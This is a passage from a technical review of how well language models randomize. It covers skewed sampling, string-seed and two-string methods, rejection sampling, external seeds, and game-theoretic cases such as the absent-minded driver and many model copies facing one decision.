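Every model failed on every distribution. Gu and colleagues calculated p-values, which give the chance that a sampler with the right distribution would produce a mismatch at least as large. The largest p-value was about 2 in 10⁴², for Gemini 3 Pro on the Gaussian. With over a thousand samples, a p-value this small rules out chance but doesn't measure the size of the error. The histograms are more informative about the errors. On the Gaussian, for example, they show that Qwen3-14B produced too many values about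 half a standard deviation from the mean on either side and too few at the mean.

The models' word choices were also skewed, and the skew changed with the order of the list. When the options were left, right, up, down and fire, the models favoured "up". When the list began with up and down, they favoured "left" and "right". The order of the options can therefore bias a model asked to randomize among named actions, even if it does not favour any particular number.

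To see whether long reasoning caused these failures, Gu and colleagues switched off thinking for the models that allow it. Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices from the digits 0 to 9 were still skewed. Qwen3-8B got worse on the integers from 1 to 100, giving 42 every time, whereas its choices with thinking on were uneven but included other numbers. Even with thinking off, Qwen3's sample reply includes a short explanation of uniform sampling before the 42, so the test compares a long trace with a short one.

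Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of reasoning more widely in *UnpredictaBench*. The benchmark asks for one sample at a time from distributions that the prompt describes in words or program code, such as the number of events in an hour at a known average rate. The score is the share of problems on which a statistical test does not distinguish 100 of the model's answers from true samples. On 398 problems, reasoning raised the score by 1.0 percentage point for Nemotron 3 Super, 3.5 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 2.3 for Qwen3-32B, and made no difference for Qwen3.5-35B. Nemotron had the highest score with reasoning, at 36.4 per cent.

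Abaskohi and colleagues also collected the numbers that appeared in the traces and tested them as if they were answers. For Qwen3.5-35B, sets of 20 numbers from the traces passed the test on 47 per cent of problems, while sets of 20 final answers passed on 17 per cent. The model often gave the same final answer after considering a wider range of numbers. For Nemotron, the traces passed on 50 per cent of problems and the answers on 84 per cent. Numbers in a trace can also be intermediate results or copies from the question, so these figures are weak evidence about imagined draws in particular.

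### Longer reasoning on two-way choices

When Xiao and colleagues asked models to reason at greater length before choosing 0 or 1, only Llama 3.1 improved consistently, and only slightly. Llama often did worse with no reasoning than with reasoning of unrestricted length.

The wording of the odds affected Llama's error more than the length of its reasoning did. When the prompt gave only the probability of a 1, Llama's average error over the 101 stated probabilities was about 25 percentage points, mostly because it chose 1 too often. When the prompt gave the probabilities of both digits, the error fell to about 12 points with one wording and about 16 with another. No single wording worked best for all four models in the study, and each model's error averaged over wordings was about 20 points. Always choosing the more likely digit would give an average error of about 25 points on the same probabilities,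 so even with reasoning these models did only slightly better than that.

The prompt also told the models that they had no computer or random number generator. This might discourage a model from imagining a draw and lead it to argue for one digit instead, but Xiao and colleagues did not compare prompts with and without the statement.

### Why reasoning helps in some tests and not in others

In these tests, reasoning usually helps a little or makes no difference, but Foster found that it made models almost always pick the likelier letter in two-way choices and doubled one model's error. The results do not contradict each other, because the experiments differ in several ways that could matter.

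One difference is the kind of target. When the odds are 0.7 to 0.3, a model can reason that one option is likelier and choose it, but it has no such reason to favor a number when all the numbers from 1 to 100 are equally likely. The models' immediate answers also differed. Qwen3-8B gave 42 in every call without thinking, so reasoning could only add variety, whereas some of Foster's models already varied their immediate answers, so reasoning could reduce that variety.

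Jang and colleagues' results for GPT-4o fit this account only in part. At odds of 0.7 to 0.3, GPT-4o always gave the more likely option, and neither reasoning prompt changed that. The silent step-by-step prompt did bring its coin flips much closer to fair. But reasoning does not always help at even odds. In Foster's test, Qwen3.8 chose the named letter 66.5 per cent of the time at even odds when it answered immediately, and 76.7 per cent of the time after reasoning.

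The models also differ. GPT-4o and the models in Xiao and colleagues' experiment are chat models that explain their answers when a prompt asks them to. Foster's models have a separate reasoning mode that developers build in through further training. In Foster's experiment, reasoning raised the error for one model, lowered it for another and barely changed it for a third, so results from one model family don't reliably predict results from another.

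The tests may also differ in whether a trace argues for an option or imagines a random draw, and it is often impossible to tell which from the answers alone. A model that favours a number near the middle of the range will show a jump in its answers near one half, as will a model that argues for the likelier option. Foster tested no probability between 1/3 and 1/2, so those results can't distinguish a jump at 0.42 or 0.47 from one at 0.5. Yang and Zhang did test 0.45, where Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never returned a 1. A model that usually drew 42 and counted numbers up to 45 as a 1 would have returned a 1 most of the time. This is evidence against that particular draw, but the model could have had a higher favourite or assigned the low numbers to 0.

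The best tested of these explanations is that imagined draws are skewed and that this skew affects the answer. Jang and colleagues compared the stated numbers with the answers that followed, and Gu and colleagues showed that the later arithmetic works when the number is truly random. But Jang and colleagues' comparison covers one older model, and the answers followed the numbers on only three of its five targets.

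The explanation that arguments cause the jump in two-way choices has less support. The replies that Foster read by hand came from the matching-pennies game, not from the prompts that simply stated a probability. The random number tool nearly eliminated the errors Foster found, but this result fits both explanations, because the tool replaces a skewed draw and may also keep the model from arguing. A better test would replace the imagined numbers in reasoning traces with truly random ones and let the model finish. If the overall frequency then matched the intended probability, the skewed draws had caused the errors. If the model still gave the more likely letter, its answer had not depended on the number.

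## Reasoning that supplies its own randomness

When a model simulates rolling a ten-sided die in its reasoning, one token determines the choice, so a bias towards one number can decide the answer. The model could instead write a few dozen characters unrelated to the options, then derive its answer from them by a fixed rule. Each trace would still determine its answer, but if the characters vary enough between calls, three traces in ten can lead to A.

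### From a string to an answer

Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, turned this idea into a prompt. It tells the model to write a complex, unpredictable string, to use all of it for any random decision, and then to answer. The prompt does not say how to get from the string to the answer. Given "Choose A with probability 0.3, otherwise B", a trace might go like this:

1. The model writes a string, such as "k7Q". Real strings are longer.
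2. It recalls each character's code in ASCII, a standard table that numbers letters, digits and punctuation marks. The codes are 107, 55 and 81.
3. It adds them up and gets 243.
4. It divides by 10 and keeps the remainder, 3.
5. It has assigned remainders 0 to 2 to A and 3 to 9 to B, so it answers B.

If all ten remainders are equally likely, the model answers A 30 per cent of the time. The randomness comes mainly from the first step, and the rest is arithmetic.

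Misaki and Akiba used another model to sort 1,200 responses from DeepSeek-R1 by the rule each followed. When the options were equally likely, R1 usually added the character codes and took a remainder. When the odds were unequal, it often multiplied each code by a different power of a base number before adding, which makes the order of the characters matter. With a base of 31, "k7Q" gives 107 + 55 × 31 + 81 × 31² = 79,653, while "Q7k", which has the same plain sum, gives 104,613. If the model divides by 100 and assigns remainders 0 to 29 to A and the rest to B, the first string leaves 53 and selects B, while the second leaves 13 and selects A.

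### Why many skewed characters can give an even result

This helps partly because the string has no obvious connection to the options. A model may favour heads over tails, or whichever option comes first, but these habits have little effect on which characters it writes. To push the result towards B, the model would have to keep a running total and adjust the last characters to suit.

The characters are still skewed, but combining them can remove most of the skew. Suppose a model writes ten independent bits, each of which is 1 with probability 0.7, and answers A if the number of ones is even. With one bit, the number of ones is even with probability 0.3 and odd with probability 0.7, a difference of 0.4. With two bits, it is even if the bits match, which has probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, so the difference is 0.58 − 0.42 = 0.16, or 0.4². Each further bit multiplies the size of the difference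 by 0.4. After ten bits, the difference is 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.0001, so the probability of an even number is about 0.00005 away from one half.

| Number of bits | Probability of an even number of ones |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30000 |
| 2 | 0.58000 |
| 3 | 0.46800 |
| 5 | 0.49488 |
| 10 | 0.50005 |

If the bits are independent, one fair bit out of ten makes the two answers equally likely, however skewed the other nine are. A string that always starts with the same characters can therefore still work, as long as enough of the later ones vary. Dependence between the bits can ruin the method. If all ten were copies of one bit, the number of ones would always be 0 or 10, both even, so the model would always answer A.

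Combining characters also makes the method less sensitive to temperature. A model that put probability 0.3 on A at the answer token would choose A only about 20 per cent of the time at T = 0.6. At that temperature, each of the ten bits would be 1 with probability 0.80 instead of 0.70, but the chance of an even number of 1s would still be within 0.004 of one half.

### What the proofs assume

Misaki and Akiba prove two theorems about how close the result comes to an even distribution. One covers adding the codes and taking a remainder. It assumes that the characters are independent of one another, although each position in the string can have its own favourites. For a divisor M, the distance from even is at most

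½ × √(M − 1) × (2d₁) × (2d₂) × … × (2dₙ)

where dᵢ is how far the remainder of the i-th character alone is from even, measured by total variation distance. The bound shrinks as the string grows, provided that most of the d values are below one half. For the ten skewed bits, M is 2 and each d is 0.2, so the bound is ½ × 0.4¹⁰, which is exactly the 0.00005 above.

This simple form of the theorem also assumes that M is prime, which 10 is not. A divisor that is not prime can preserve a pattern in the characters. For example, if a model wrote only characters with even codes, every sum would be even, and the only possible remainders on division by 10 would be 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. A model that chose A for remainders from 0 to 2 would then choose it about 40 per cent of the time, however long the string.

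The other theorem allows each character to depend on the ones before it, as in text from a language model. It requires every character to have at least some minimum probability at every position, whatever the model has already written. It also requires the rule to be a hash function (a function that scrambles its input) picked at random from a suitable family, though one pick can serve for all calls. But a model devises its own rule after it has written the string, so it could in principle choose a rule that leads to a particular answer. Both theorems also assume that the model does the arithmetic correctly.

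### How close it comes to a real generator

Misaki and Akiba tested five models in ten batches of 100 calls per target. The comparison prompt also asked for careful reasoning, so the main difference was the string. They measured error as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the target and observed distributions, multiplied by 1,000, which is zero when the two are identical. For a coin meant to land heads 30 per cent of the time, the string cut DeepSeek-R1's error from 69.6 to 1.5. An ordinary software random number generator scored 1.9. The table shows the same experiment as the average gap, in percentage points, between the target and observed share of heads.

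| Model | Gap without a string | Gap with a string |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.0 | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.7 | 6.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 29.6 | 4.5 |
| o4-mini | 28.0 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.2 | 4.3 |
| Software generator | – | 4.0 |

GPT-4o's gap of 30.0 means it never answered heads without the string. The software generator's gap comes entirely from the small batches, since 100 unbiased draws miss the target by about 3.7 points on average. Batches this small can't reveal a small bias, because a method that is off by two points would show an average gap of only about 4.0. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B may therefore be off by a few points, while GPT-4o and o4-mini are clearly biased.

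With DeepSeek-R1, the string also did better than a higher temperature, example draws in the prompt, and a list of the model's earlier choices. The next best method used 50 rewordings of the prompt with the options in random order. It did well when the options were equally likely, because it averages out preferences for particular positions, but worse when the odds were unequal.

The researchers also had a model play rock-paper-scissors against ten strong programs from an online competition site, in matches of 100 games. The programs received the history of all earlier moves, but the model received none of it. With the string, the model's average score was close to zero, which is what random play earns on average against any opponent. The model lost when prompted to play the equilibrium mix without a string, and lost consistently when it could choose freely.

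Longer reasoning also helped. Misaki and Akiba varied how many tokens a 32-billion-parameter model, s1.1, spent on reasoning when it wrote a string and derived a number from 0 to 127 from it. The numbers were much more evenly spread after 30,000 tokens than after 512. In a second test, at temperature zero, strings written after longer reasoning were harder to compress. But a complex string can still be predictable. The strings in that test differed because the model saw its earlier ones and had to write a new one each time. In a fresh call, the model has no earlier strings to see.

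### How it fails

A short string contains too little randomness for the rule to work well. Misaki and Akiba tested different string lengths with DeepSeek-R1 on a target with nine options, one at 36 per cent and the others at 8 per cent each. With 8 characters, the total variation distance from the target was 0.45, about the same as without a string. It fell to 0.22 with 16 characters and 0.14 with 24, close to the software generator's 0.13, then rose to 0.26 with 128. They suggest that the distance rose because the model makes more arithmetic errors on long strings.

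Small models may lack the skill to devise and carry out a rule. On a fair coin, the string worsened the Jensen–Shannon score of Qwen3-1.7B from 20.8 to 106.7, and that of Qwen3-4B from 1.4 to 7.5. A version of Qwen3-4B trained specifically to reason did much better. On a coin meant to land heads 30 per cent of the time, its score fell from 117.3, the value for a model that never answers heads, to 2.1.

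QwQ-32B gave biased answers when it ignored most of its string. Of 1,000 strings that it wrote for a fair coin, 947 started with the digit 7. This did not bias the answer when the model used the whole string, but in 50 responses it used only the first character. In 45 of these the first character was a 7, and the model answered tails 43 times. These 50 responses shifted the overall frequency of tails by about two percentage points.

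The model also has to write out its working. Misaki and Akiba warn that a reasoning model may otherwise make up a derivation that never uses the string. This is a particular concern when users can't see the model's full reasoning.

*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* reports similar problems in the models it tested. The string helped when a model followed the instructions reliably, but it was brittle, took more computation per answer and worked less well than training the model to sample. However, that training lowered many models' scores on arithmetic problems.

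### Newer models and a second string

*Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (Guo, Lv and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on more recent models. The researchers first asked each of six models for 1,000 strings of 16 characters drawn from the 95 printable ASCII characters. None chose characters evenly. Claude Opus 4.6 used 68 of the 95, and Kimi-K2.5 used only 29. In a separate test, Qwen3.5-27B began many of its strings with the same eight characters, "K7mP9xQ2".

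The ten-bit example shows that a sum can be almost evenly distributed even when its characters are not, so Guo and colleagues go too far in arguing that any method based on a single string inherits these biases. Repeated openings are a more serious problem. If the first eight of 16 characters are always the same, only the other eight can supply any randomness.

Their remedy is to have the model write two strings, shuffle each one, and compare them position by position. A position gives a 1 if the first string's character has the higher code and a 0 otherwise. If the shuffled strings were "k7Q" and "x4Z", the result would be 010. As a binary fraction this is 2/8, or 0.25, which is below 0.3, so the choice is A. Three bits are too few to give A a probability of 0.3, but 16 are enough.

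The comparison works because two characters from the same distribution, even a skewed one, are equally likely to be the higher one. But ties count as 0, so the probability of a 1 is (1 − γ)/2, where γ is the chance of a tie. Later bits do not average out this small error, because the first bit alone decides whether the number is above or below one half. If 5 per cent of comparisons were ties and the bits were independent, the model would choose A about 33 per cent of the time.

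Guo and colleagues tested the methods by asking for random numbers, including numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. They compared the share of answers below each threshold with the correct share and measured the largest gap. A model could use one of these evenly spread numbers to choose between A and B by answering A whenever the number is below the intended probability of A. The gap is therefore also the largest error in how often the model would choose A, whatever the intended probability. The table gives the gap in percentage points. In batches of 200 numbers, a perfect generator's gap would exceed 9.6 points only about one time in twenty.

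| Model | Direct request | One string | Two strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.7 | 24.1 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.2 | 37.3 | 8.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 30.3 | 11.7 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 26.8 | 18.4 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.2 | 16.2 | 8.9 |

A single string helped four of the five models, but left errors much larger than DeepSeek-R1's on the coin. The test was difficult for the method because the strings had 16 characters, while R1 had done best with about 24, and because the models had to produce a decimal instead of choosing from a short list. Misaki and Akiba had also found only a small improvement on decimals, from 22.0 to 18.7 points for R1. One possible reason is that models divide the sum of the character codes by the largest possible sum, which bunches the results in the middle.

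A single string also failed to produce the intended probabilities on choices from a short list. When Qwen3.5-9B had to write medical questions with the correct answer spread evenly over four positions, it put the answer in position C 63.9 per cent of the time without a string and 37.6 per cent with one. The two-string comparison brought all four positions to between 24 and 26 per cent. In another task, the model had to describe people, 49.5 per cent of whom should be men. The share of men was 22.2 per cent without a string, 16.4 per cent with one and 52.3 per cent with the comparison.

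Guo and colleagues traced most of the remaining error to the strings. When a program did all the arithmetic on Claude Opus 4.6's strings, the worst error was 34.2 points before the model shuffled them and 13.7 after, compared with 5.5 for strings from a software generator. Arithmetic mistakes mattered less. MiniMax-M2.5 did the comparison step correctly in fewer than a quarter of calls, but its mistakes barely changed the overall distribution. A mistake can change a single answer without favouring any particular answer across many calls. Guo and colleagues still advise against the method where security or money is at stake, because someone who knows the prompt may be able to predict the strings.

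### Asking the model to accept or reject

Xiao and colleagues left the random decision to the model, but asked it to accept or reject a proposed option instead of choosing one itself. Their method adapts rejection sampling, a standard way to draw from one distribution using samples from another. A program flips a fair coin to propose an option, and the prompt gives the model the target odds, the coin's odds and the proposed option. If the model rejects the option, the program makes a new proposal in a new call to the model. They call this verbalized rejection sampling because the prompt describes the procedure in words.

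The correct probability of accepting a proposal x is

P(x) / (M × Q(x))

where P(x) is its target probability, Q(x) is the probability that the coin proposes it, and M is the largest value of P(x)/Q(x) among the options. For the 0.3 prompt, M is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. The model should accept B with probability 0.7/(1.4 × 0.5) = 1 and A with probability 0.3/(1.4 × 0.5) = 3/7, or about 0.43. Out of 70 proposals, 35 would be B, all accepted, and 35 would be A, of which 15 would be accepted. That makes 15 As in 50 answers, or 30 per cent.

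Xiao and colleagues tested the method on the same 101 probabilities they had used for direct requests. The table gives Llama 3.1's average gap, in percentage points, between the stated probability of a 1 and the observed share of 1s.

| What the prompt stated | Direct request | Accept or reject |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a 1 | 25.1 | 5.7 |
| Probability of a 0 | 24.5 | 7.6 |
| Both probabilities, one wording | 12.4 | 5.3 |
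| Both probabilities, another wording | 16.4 | 5.5 |
| Average | 19.6 | 6.0 |

With 100 answers per probability, a perfect sampler would show a gap of about 3 points. The method also improved the other three models, in most cases cutting the error by more than half.

This is surprising because accepting with probability 0.43 is as much a random choice as answering A with probability 0.3. One reason the method works better is that whenever the target isn't 50–50, the model should always accept one of the two options. Llama was good at that, so its bias affected only proposals of the other option, which make up half the total. If it accepts A 33 per cent of the time instead of 43, A's final share is 0.33/1.33, or 24.8 per cent, instead of 30. An error of ten points in the acceptance rate becomes an error of about five in the final share.

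Xiao and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the model always accepts the option it should always accept, and its acceptance probability for the other option is off by at most c, the method beats a direct draw with an error of the same size as long as c is less than 1/max(p, 1 − p) − 1, where p is the target probability. For p = 0.3 the limit is about 0.43, so the method can beat a direct draw even when the acceptance probability is far off. For p = 0.05 the limit is only about 0.05.

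To check whether the wording of the prompt was responsible, they removed the coin. The program always proposed a 1, and they adjusted the stated odds so that the correct acceptance probability took the same 101 values. The average gap was 11.7 points, smaller than with a direct request but about twice that of the full method. The model's reasoning usually left M out of the calculation. When the prompt told it to include M, the calculation became correct but the gap rose to 18.3 points, almost as large as with a direct request. So the wording helped for reasons unrelated to correct reasoning about the odds, and most of the reliable gain came from the procedure.

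The four models in this experiment were chat models whose answers varied from call to call. A reasoning model that always gives the likelier reply would gain less. For targets below one third, the correct probability of accepting A is below one half, so this model would always reject A and produce only Bs. Between one third and two thirds, it would accept everything, and its answers would repeat the coin flips. Its average error over all targets would be about 14 points, compared with 25 for a model that directly picks the likelier option. On the 0.3 prompt, however, it would still never answer A.

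The method also relies on an outside program to flip the coins, and that program could just as easily draw A with probability 0.3. Each answer takes an average of M calls, which is 1.4 for the 0.3 prompt and approaches 2 for extreme odds.

### A seed from outside

Gu and colleagues also supplied the randomness from outside, but had the model do the rest in its reasoning. In one example, the prompt gave Qwen3-32B the number 0.6394 and asked for a random colour from a list of seven. The model multiplied 0.6394 by 7 to get 4.48, rounded down to 4 and, counting from zero, chose the fifth colour, purple. To sample from a bell curve, models look for the value with the given share of the curve below it, which takes harder arithmetic. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 could convert numbers into evenly distributed digits but failed on the bell curve, and the 1.7-billion-parameter version failed on both.

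Gu and colleagues then had models act as a pseudo-random generator, a program that turns a starting number, the seed, into a sequence of numbers that look random but follow entirely from the seed. A toy version might multiply the seed by 21, add 7 and keep the last two digits, so a seed of 42 gives 889, which becomes 89. Each prompt contained the code of a real generator and a different seed, and the models worked through the code in their reasoning without running it. The table shows how often they got the result the program would have given.

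| Model | Digit from 0 to 9, exact match | Number from 0 to 1, within 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 21.3% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.6% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 92.3% |

The larger models' outputs were therefore close to evenly distributed. They did worse on the bell curve, which needs two random numbers per sample, because by the second one the generator's internal number was so large that they made mistakes when multiplying it.

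The approach still depends on someone supplying a new seed for every call, because the seeds that models choose are skewed. A random string is also a seed that the model makes up, but it varies more than a favourite number such as 1234, because a model can favour one character at each position of a 24-character string and still write a different string almost every time. This advantage shrinks when a model repeats long stretches of its string, as Qwen3.5-27B did.

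Simulating a generator in text also requires a long calculation for every random choice, which Gu and colleagues consider impractical for agents that sample often. Letting the model write and run code takes less computation, but the Gemini models got the same values in separate calls even though they called Python's random number function correctly. This probably happened because the environment that ran the code started from the same seed each time. Telling the models to set the seed from the current time fixed this for Gemini 3 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 didn't always follow the instruction, and calls made at almost the same moment could still get similar seeds.

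A tool that returns a finished random number avoids these steps. When Foster's models used such a tool, they came within about three points of the stated odds. Gu and colleagues propose a sampler that tracks its own state between calls, so the model doesn't have to choose a seed for any call.

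## When many copies of a model face the same decision

A company can run thousands of copies of one model and send many of them the same prompt. Each copy sees only the prompt, not what the others choose. If the outcome depends on their combined choices, it matters whether the copies choose independently as well as whether they make each choice with the right overall frequency. Game theorists studied an earlier version of this problem in a puzzle about a forgetful driver.

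### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a driver planning a late trip home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. A driver who passes both ends up at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and the driver cannot remember whether they have already passed one. Losing information one used to have is called imperfect recall.

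A fixed plan cannot get the driver home, because it prescribes the same choice at both exits. Always leaving earns 0 and always continuing earns 1. Suppose instead that the driver continues with probability p at each exit. The chance of leaving at the second exit is then p(1 − p) and the chance of passing both is p², so the average payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is greatest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Even a fair coin earns 1.25, which is better than any fixed plan.

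Unlike a matching pennies player whose opponent already plays 50–50, the driver does strictly better by mixing than by making any fixed choice, even though there is no opponent. Piccione and Rubinstein prove a result they credit to Isbell, that a single decision-maker can do strictly better by randomizing only under absentmindedness, when the same decision can come up twice without the decision-maker knowing. Otherwise the payoff is linear in the probabilities at each decision, so some fixed choice does at least as well. The driver's payoff contains p² because the same probability p applies at both exits.

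The advantage of randomizing can grow with more exits. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three indistinguishable decisions, where leaving at the third pays 10, never leaving pays 1, and leaving earlier pays 0. Always continuing earns 1, while continuing with probability 20/27 (about 0.74) at each decision earns about 1.83 on average.

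### One draw for the trip or a new draw at each exit

The driver could choose a whole plan at random before setting off, for example "always continue" with probability 2/3 and "always leave" with probability 1/3. In problems with several decisions, game theorists use the term mixed strategy only for this method. The driver could instead use a behavioural strategy, which makes a new random draw at each decision. The table compares the two methods at a 2/3 probability of continuing.

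| Method | Leaves at first exit | Leaves at second exit | Passes both | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draw for the whole trip | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| A new draw at each exit | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 1.33 |

In a theorem published in 1953, Kuhn showed that the two methods can always produce the same outcomes when players have perfect recall, meaning that they remember everything they have learned and done. A player who remembers the first choice can make the second depend on it, and can therefore imitate any plan chosen at the start. Kuhn also showed that this equivalence requires perfect recall, according to *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026). *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) argues that mixed strategies are a poor fit for forgetful players, because carrying a plan from one decision to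 the next requires some memory.

### A model at each exit

Piccione and Rubinstein mention another reading of the problem, also from Isbell, in which the decision-maker is an organization whose many agents share the same interests and follow the same simple instructions. A developer who sends one prompt to many copies of a model is in a similar position. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) argues that imperfect recall is easier to model for AI agents than for people, because it is clear what an AI agent will remember.

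Suppose a program drives the car and makes a fresh call to a model at each exit. The prompt describes the highway and the payoffs but does not identify the exit. If the overall frequency of continuing is m, the average payoff is 4m − 3m². No published experiment appears to have had a language model play this game, so the payoffs for models here are calculations. Tewolde and colleagues tested optimization algorithms on 61 imperfect-recall problems. *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations* (2025) is about converting written game descriptions, including one of the driver, into formal game trees.

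A model whose frequency is off by d loses 3d², so a ten-point error lowers the payoff by only 0.03. Any frequency between 1/3 and 1 does better than always continuing. But a model may work out 2/3 correctly and then argue for the same option in every trace, which loses much more. The table shows four conclusions that a model might reach in every call.

| Conclusion at each exit | Frequency of continuing | Average payoff |
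|---|---|---|
| Continue with probability 2/3, and do so | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Continue with probability 4/9, and do so | 0.44 | 1.19 |
| Continue, because 2/3 is more than 1/3 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Leave, because leaving now seems to pay 2 | 0 | 0.00 |

The last conclusion comes from a calculation that Piccione and Rubinstein use to show why the problem looks paradoxical. A driver who plans always to continue will pass both exits, so a driver who reaches one should think it equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving then seems to give a payoff of 4 half the time, an average of 2, compared with 1 for continuing. But if every copy reasons like this, every trip ends at the first exit with a payoff of 0.

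The figure of 4/9 comes from a more careful version of the same calculation. The driver estimates the chance of being at each exit and assumes that any probability chosen now will also apply at the other exit. The result is too cautious because the calculation double-counts trips that reach the second exit, once at each exit.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that the driver weighs different considerations when planning the trip and when acting at an exit, but that this creates no inconsistency. In their analysis, the driver at an exit controls only the current choice and takes the choice at the other exit as fixed. If the plan is to continue with probability 2/3, the driver reaches the second exit two thirds as often as the first, so the current exit is the first with probability 3/5. Continuing yields an average of 2 from the first exit and 1 from the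 second, or 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6. Leaving yields 2/5 × 4, which is also 1.6. Neither option is better, so the driver has no reason to abandon the plan.

Piccione and Rubinstein accept that this assumption removes the conflict but do not think it is always the right one. Both views apply in part to copies of a model. One copy's draw does not change what the other copy draws, as Aumann and colleagues assume. But an argument that persuades one copy will often persuade the other, so anyone choosing a prompt has to compare the payoffs when all copies use the same frequency. Because the two options tie at 1.6, a model may also argue from indifference, as models do in matching pennies. A single copy loses nothing by continuing, but if every copy continues for that reason, the payoff falls from 1.33 to 1.

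The program could solve the driver's problem better by putting the exit number in the prompt than by improving the randomness. The model could then continue at the first exit and leave at the second, which earns 4 every time.

### Copies that share a reasoning trace

To save computation, the program might have the model reason once before the trip and reuse that reasoning trace at both exits, sampling only a new answer each time. The two answers are then no longer independent, because they share a trace.

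Let pᵣ be the probability of continuing given trace r. After that trace, the average payoff is 4pᵣ − 3pᵣ². Averaging over traces gives 4m − 3E[pᵣ²]. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so the payoff is

4m − 3m² − 3Var(pᵣ)

Sharing the trace therefore lowers the program's expected payoff by three times the between-trace variance. If the trace leaves the choice random, with pᵣ equal to 2/3 every time, the variance is zero and the expected payoff is still 1.33. If the trace determines the choice, the variance is m(1 − m) and the expected payoff is m. At m = 2/3 that is 0.67, half the payoff from fresh calls. A shared trace that determines the choice amounts to one random draw for the whole trip, while fresh traces give a new draw at each exit. These are Kuhn's two kinds of randomizing.

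In between, the payoff at m = 2/3 is 4/3 minus two thirds of the share of variance that lies between traces. Once that share exceeds one half, continuing with frequency 2/3 under a shared trace gives a lower payoff than always continuing. If the shared trace fully determines the choice, the best frequency of continuing is 1 instead of 2/3, so it depends on how the program uses the model.

If the copies share only the first part of a trace and write the rest separately, the loss is three times the variance of the probability of continuing at the point where they diverge. The loss is small if they diverge before the reasoning has favoured either option, and nearly as large as if they shared the whole trace if they diverge after a decisive sentence.

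The same distinction applies when the program makes the random draw. Suppose a model always picks whichever option the prompt lists first, as Gemma 4 did in one of Foster's games. If the program shuffles the order before each call, the model continues half the time, independently at each exit, and earns 1.25 on average. If the program shuffles once per trip, the model makes the same choice at both exits and earns 0.5 on average.

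### A shared skew is not a shared draw

Two fresh calls with the same prompt have the same probability of giving each answer, but they are independent, like two tosses of one bent coin. The first toss helps predict the second only for someone who doesn't know the coin's odds, because a head suggests that the coin favours heads. Similarly, if a model is known to continue with a frequency of 2/3, its choice at one exit doesn't help predict its choice at the other. The calls are not independent if something outside the model links them, such as a code environment that starts from the same random seed each time.

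A shared skew can do harm on its own. In the server patrol test by Gu and colleagues, the attacker would have succeeded 75 per cent of the time against an even patrol, but 96.6 per cent of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9 per cent against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

These figures mean that Gemini 3 Flash inspected its least-watched server about 35 times in 1,024 calls, and the other two models each inspected theirs about once. Chance would make even a fair patrol slightly uneven, but its least-watched server would typically still receive about 240 inspections. Making more calls doesn't correct the skew, and it gives the attacker more chances to learn it.

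Suppose the operator responded by sending ten copies to inspect servers for every request, and an attack succeeded only if none of them inspected the target. The table shows how often the attacker would succeed if the measured rates stayed the same.

| How the ten copies choose | Attacker's success |
|---|---|
| Fresh calls with even odds | 5.6% |
| Fresh calls with Gemini 3 Flash's skew | 70.8% |
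| Fresh calls with Gemini 3.1 Pro's skew | 99.0% |
| One shared trace that settles the choice, with even odds across traces | 75% |
| The program assigns a server to each copy | 0% |

The copies that share a reasoning trace choose with the intended probabilities, but they all inspect the same server, so ten inspections protect no better than one. The skewed copies choose independently, but they nearly always leave the same server uninspected.

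Someone who learns a model's skew from one user's output can also exploit it against other users. Gemini models tend to make C the correct answer when asked to write a multiple-choice question, so a student who noticed this in one teacher's quiz could use it on other teachers' Gemini-written quizzes. Foster makes the same point about strategic decisions. If many firms delegate to one model, an opponent could use its experience against one firm's agent to beat the others, and learning the model's weaknesses becomes more useful as more firms use it.

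### Spreading copies over several tasks

Copies sometimes do best by choosing differently, for example when ten copies each pick one of ten bug reports to work on. If each copy chose in a fresh call with even odds, they would cover about 6.5 different reports on average, because some would pick the same one. If each chose the same favourite report 78 per cent of the time and split the rest evenly, they would cover about three. If they all shared a reasoning trace that settled the choice, they would cover only one. If a program numbered the copies and gave each its own report, they would cover all ten.

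Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how often fresh calls to the same model give the same answer. They queried 16 models 50 times on each of 12 open questions, such as naming a city or a colour. When a model would be rewarded only for differing from another language model, two calls still matched 27 per cent of the time on average, slightly more often than two random picks from a list of four answers would. Human participants, rewarded for differing from another person, matched about 4 per cent of the time. The models' reasoning often included the point that an obscure answer would be safer, but the copies could still pick the same obscure answer.

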